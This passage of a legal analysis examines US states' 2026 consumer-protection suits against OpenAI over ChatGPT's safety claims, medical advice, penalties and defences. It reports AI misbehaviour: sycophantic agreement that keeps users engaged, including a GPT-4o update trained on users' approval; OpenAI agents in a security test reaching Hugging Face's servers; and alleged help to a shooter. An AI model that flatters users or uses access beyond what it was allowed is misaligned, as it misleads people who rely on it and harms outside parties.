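| Hidden use of a human-like manner and sycophancy to make users dependent | Deception by omission | Design, and silence about it |
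| A dangerous, addictive product without adequate testing or age checks | Unfairness | Design |
| "Unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice | Unfairness | Outputs |
| Poorly secured test environments, and hacking incidents hidden from consumers | Deception | Silence about security |

Arizona calls ChatGPT's medical advice unfair instead of deceptive, even though a wrong medical answer is the most obvious false statement in the table. This may be sensible, because the state then doesn't need to persuade a court that each answer was OpenAI's own statement. But Arizona will probably have to meet the federal unfairness test, which weighs injury against benefits, because its statute lets courts use the FTC's interpretations as a guide.

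The experiment with the two patients is evidence on both injury and benefit. Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems. People who could ask a chatbot identified the right condition no more often than people who used whatever they normally would at home, which undermines the argument that better diagnosis outweighs the harm from bad answers. But when given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. Much of the failure therefore came from what people left out of their questions or did with the replies. OpenAI could also point out that the experiment used models that it and other companies have since replaced.

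Florida's suit is broader, with ten claims by the count of PPC Land, a marketing news site, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. The fraud claim fits the advertising best because people approved it and may have known what it left out. Florida will have to prove that knowledge and provide evidence from users who relied on the advertising, since the state itself did not. Negligence and strict liability fit the design allegations better.

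Some states have laws protecting children that apply even if nobody was misled. Montana's privacy law forbids a company from using a design feature that significantly increases or extends a minor's use of a service unless the minor, or a parent if the minor is a child, has consented. If ChatGPT's flattery keeps a 15-year-old talking, Montana can argue that OpenAI needed consent even if everything ChatGPT said was true. Nebraska is suing under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act and two consumer statutes, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

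The security allegations have less to do with what ChatGPT says. In July, OpenAI agents running a security test gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. The incident helps a deception claim only if OpenAI had led consumers to believe its tests were secure and that belief mattered to them. A business that lets OpenAI's agents use its computers would probably care, but someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes might not.

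### Agreement and compassion as deceptive practices

Iowa alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Consumer protection law deals mainly with misleading factual claims, but much flattery, such as "What a great idea," only expresses an opinion.

Agreement is different when it concerns a fact. If a man writes that a mole on his back is surely harmless and the chatbot says he is right, it has made a factual claim about his health. If that claim is false, it may be more dangerous than an ordinary hallucination, because it confirms what he hoped and gives him a reason to stop looking, while a false answer that surprised him might prompt him to check it.

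Feigned compassion is harder to treat as deception. "I understand how you feel" is presumably untrue when a chatbot says it, but most adults know that ChatGPT is software. Florida relies on an experiment in which participants chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5, then judged which was human, and chose GPT-4.5 more often. The experiment shows that GPT-4.5 imitates people very well, but its participants, unlike ChatGPT's users, did not know which partner was the machine.

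A better argument is that users misunderstand why ChatGPT agrees with them. Someone who asks for an honest opinion of a business plan expects the answer to depend on the plan. If OpenAI trained the model to please her so that she would keep using it, the praise misleads her about why she received it, even though she knows she is talking to a machine. Arizona's omission count comes close to this argument, since it accuses OpenAI of hiding the technique. The FTC's theory of undisclosed steering is similar.

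The states would still need evidence of what OpenAI intended. In April 2025 the company released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the release. This is good evidence that OpenAI knew that rewarding a model for users' approval can produce sycophancy, but weaker evidence that it wanted sycophancy, because it withdrew the update and publicly explained the mistake.

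A lonely 13-year-old may take "I care about you" more literally than an adult would, and a person with delusions may not realise that ChatGPT tends to agree with its users. Under the FTC's approach, a court would judge the effect on a vulnerable group only if OpenAI had aimed its product at that group. Florida cites posts promoting ChatGPT as safe for teenagers to try to show that OpenAI aimed it at families. Showing that OpenAI aimed it at people with delusions would be much harder.

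### How much intent each state must prove

None of four of the states' main consumer statutes requires proof of fraud for every violation, but they differ over omissions and penalties.

| State | False statements | Omissions | Maximum ordinary penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | No intent to deceive | Intent that others rely on the omission | $10,000, if the violation was wilful |
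| Iowa | No intent to deceive, at least for an injunction or repayment | Intent that others rely on the omission | $40,000, with no mention of wilfulness |
| Florida | Likely effect on consumers | Likely effect on consumers | $10,000, if the violation was wilful |
| Kansas | The company knew or had reason to know | The omission was wilful | $10,000, with no further requirement |

In Arizona and Iowa, a practice can break the law whether or not anyone "has in fact been misled". Arizona's courts have held since 1981 that the state must prove only that the company intended to do the act. If OpenAI published a false statement about human oversight, Arizona would not have to show that anyone at the company knew it was false or that any parent believed it.

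Claims about omissions are harder to prove in these two states. Florida complains that the farm advertisement left out the risk of errors. On the same facts, Iowa would have to prove that OpenAI intended people to rely on the omission. It might be enough that OpenAI intended farmers to trust ChatGPT, and a court could infer this from the advertisement, since the company wanted them to use the product. OpenAI could reply that it displays a warning about mistakes in the chat window, so it could hardly have wanted farmers to remain unaware of errors. That reply would be weaker for sycophancy, because a warning about mistakes doesn't disclose that the model may have learned to agree with users.

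The eight October suits accuse OpenAI of "willful" conduct, a charge that appears in the headline of Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026). Penalties in Arizona and Florida depend on wilfulness. In Arizona, a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was of the kind the statute prohibits, and Florida's definition is similar. Carelessness can therefore be enough for a fine, although under *Derry v Peek* it is never enough for fraud. OpenAI's internal test results would matter a great deal in deciding whether a violation was wilful, but they are irrelevant to whether an advertisement was likely to mislead.

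Florida argues that the design of ChatGPT as a friend to teenagers is "at very best" reckless and "at worst" wilful. Under Florida's definition, the state does not need to prove wilfulness. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, has quoted Altman's remark to Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. The remark suggests that Altman knew there were risks in general, but it doesn't show that he knew a particular safety claim was false. Because he made it to a journalist, it also weakens any argument that OpenAI was hiding the risks.

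### What counts as one violation

Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that Arkansas is seeking $10,000 for each violation and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person. Suppose ChatGPT gave the same wrong answer about a medicine to 30 people in Arkansas and hurt six who were older or disabled. If each answer is a violation, the maximum is 30 × $10,000 plus 6 × $10,000, or $360,000. If the only violation was OpenAI's decision to let ChatGPT answer medical questions, the maximum is $10,000, or $20,000 if the additional penalty applies.

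The choice matters far more for a safety claim that anyone could see. In a hypothetical example, OpenAI makes one misleading claim about safety in 50 online posts, and 500,000 people in Arkansas each have 40 conversations with ChatGPT.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | 1 | $10,000 |
| Each post | 50 | $500,000 |
| Each user | 500,000 | $5 billion |
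| Each conversation | 20,000,000 | $200 billion |

The last figure is more than eleven times the $18 billion that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed in August 2026 to pay to settle child safety claims by nearly every state. A judge is unlikely to impose it, because the statutes set maximums, judges can choose a much smaller amount per violation, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. But a company negotiating a settlement has to consider the risk.

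Courts in earlier cases have had to decide how to count violations. In 1973 the California Supreme Court considered encyclopaedia salesmen who told several lies to each household, and it counted the number of people who heard the lies, not the number of lies. In 2012 an Arkansas judge fined a Johnson & Johnson company $2,500 for each of more than 4,500 letters that misled doctors about an antipsychotic drug, about $11 million in total. The state's supreme court overturned the judgment two years later because the trial judge had admitted improper evidence.

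Under Iowa's statute, a course of conduct does not become several violations "merely because the conduct is repeated to more than one person". This helps OpenAI with its advertisements, because the same farm video counts once however many people watch it. It is less clear how the rule applies to a language model, which writes a new answer for each user. Iowa could argue that 30 answers to 30 different questions are 30 acts, with a maximum penalty of $1.2 million. OpenAI would say that releasing the model was a single act, with a maximum penalty of $40,000. OpenAI's argument seems stronger if all 30 answers contain the same error for the same reason than if the model made 30 unrelated mistakes.

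If a court counts outputs, the state has to prove what ChatGPT said. In 2022, a California appeals court struck about $42 million from a penalty against Johnson & Johnson because there was no evidence of what its sales staff had said to doctors in conversation. It upheld $302 million for written marketing. ChatGPT's conversations are in writing, and OpenAI keeps many of them, so the state would not have the same difficulty.

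Nobody could read 20 million conversations, so the state would need a sample. If experts read 2,000 random conversations and found dangerous medical errors in 40, the estimated rate would be 2 per cent, or 400,000 conversations, but the true number could easily be between about 280,000 and 520,000. At $10,000 per violation, the maximum penalty would be uncertain by more than $2 billion. OpenAI would surely object to paying for violations that no one had identified, and users might object to strangers reading their medical questions.

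The lawyers may also benefit from a high count. Steven Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, asked for approval to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingent fee to investigate OpenAI and handle any lawsuit. Under such a fee, lawyers normally receive a share of whatever the state recovers. This lets a small state afford a case against a very large company, but it rewards lawyers more for recovering money than for securing better warnings.

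### OpenAI's answers and its likely defences

OpenAI's public responses mostly concern children. It told the Associated Press that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian, and that the version for teenagers has safeguards against content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It also said that ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks. After Florida sued, OpenAI described a tool that estimates users' ages and gives them the more protective version when their age is uncertain, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

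OpenAI adds that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That is a fair reply to the claim that the product is addictive for most of them. But the most serious allegations are about heavy users, and a low average doesn't rule out a small group of them. If 95 of 100 teenagers spent ten minutes a day and the other five spent an hour and a half, the average would be 14 minutes.

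OpenAI's best defence on reliability is probably that it tells users, in a notice in the chat window, that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Similar warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim in Georgia. It could add that car advertisements don't mention crashes, because everybody knows that cars crash. Florida would reply that OpenAI's advertisements show ChatGPT doing work in which a mistake could ruin a harvest, and that a small notice seen later does not correct the first impression. A warning that answers may be wrong also does not address whether the product is safe for teenagers.

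OpenAI can argue that much of its marketing is vague praise. No consumer would take literally the idea of a team of people with doctorates in a phone. The word "safe" is harder to dismiss when a company uses it with parents, who may rely on it when deciding whether to let a child use the product. Bernard and Hendrix mention a more specific statement, OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. A court could check that pledge against the company's records. But the states would have to show that it mattered to ordinary consumers, most of whom had probably never heard of it. They would also have to deal with the rule that a broken promise is not a false statement if the company meant to keep it.

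OpenAI has different defences for individual outputs. It can argue that ChatGPT's answer about a tax form is not a statement by the company, and it may also rely on section 230, although its own model wrote the words. The courts in Munich and Hamm rejected similar arguments about authorship under German law. The Arizona and Iowa statutes give OpenAI another argument, because they cover deception "in connection with" the sale or advertisement of merchandise, and an answer about income tax does not advertise anything. The states could reply that subscribers pay for the answers, but many people use ChatGPT without paying. These difficulties probably explain why the states focus so heavily on the marketing.

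Proving causation is a serious problem for only some of the claims. Arizona can win an injunction against a false safety claim without proving that it hurt anyone. To recover damages for negligence, a state has to connect ChatGPT's responses to a particular injury, which is hardest when another person's decision led directly to the harm. Florida alleges that ChatGPT helped a student prepare a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI would argue that the gunman caused the deaths, and a court would have to decide whether the company should have foreseen such use and whether a refusal would have changed anything. Neither question has much to do with deception, since nobody alleges that ChatGPT deceived the gunman.

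### Orders to stop, and what they would stop

An order against deception normally forbids the false claim or requires a disclosure. According to EPIC, an American privacy organisation, Florida is asking for one that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. Like Workado, OpenAI could comply by changing only its advertisements.

Some states want much more. According to Stan, Arkansas has asked the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until independent monitors find its safeguards effective. The state also wants to ban self-improving models unless OpenAI first proves that they would behave in line with human values. These orders have little to do with a misleading claim about ChatGPT, so Arkansas would need to base them on its negligence, nuisance or product design claims, or persuade the court that no disclosure could make the testing acceptable.

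Florida's request for a temporary injunction is likely to test this first. The state made the request on 28 September, and Stan describes it as asking to halt ChatGPT's development while the case continues. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the motion as under deliberation. To grant it, the judge would only have to decide that Florida is likely enough to win and that the order would serve the public, not that OpenAI deceived anybody. If the judge denies it, Florida could still try to prove deception at trial.
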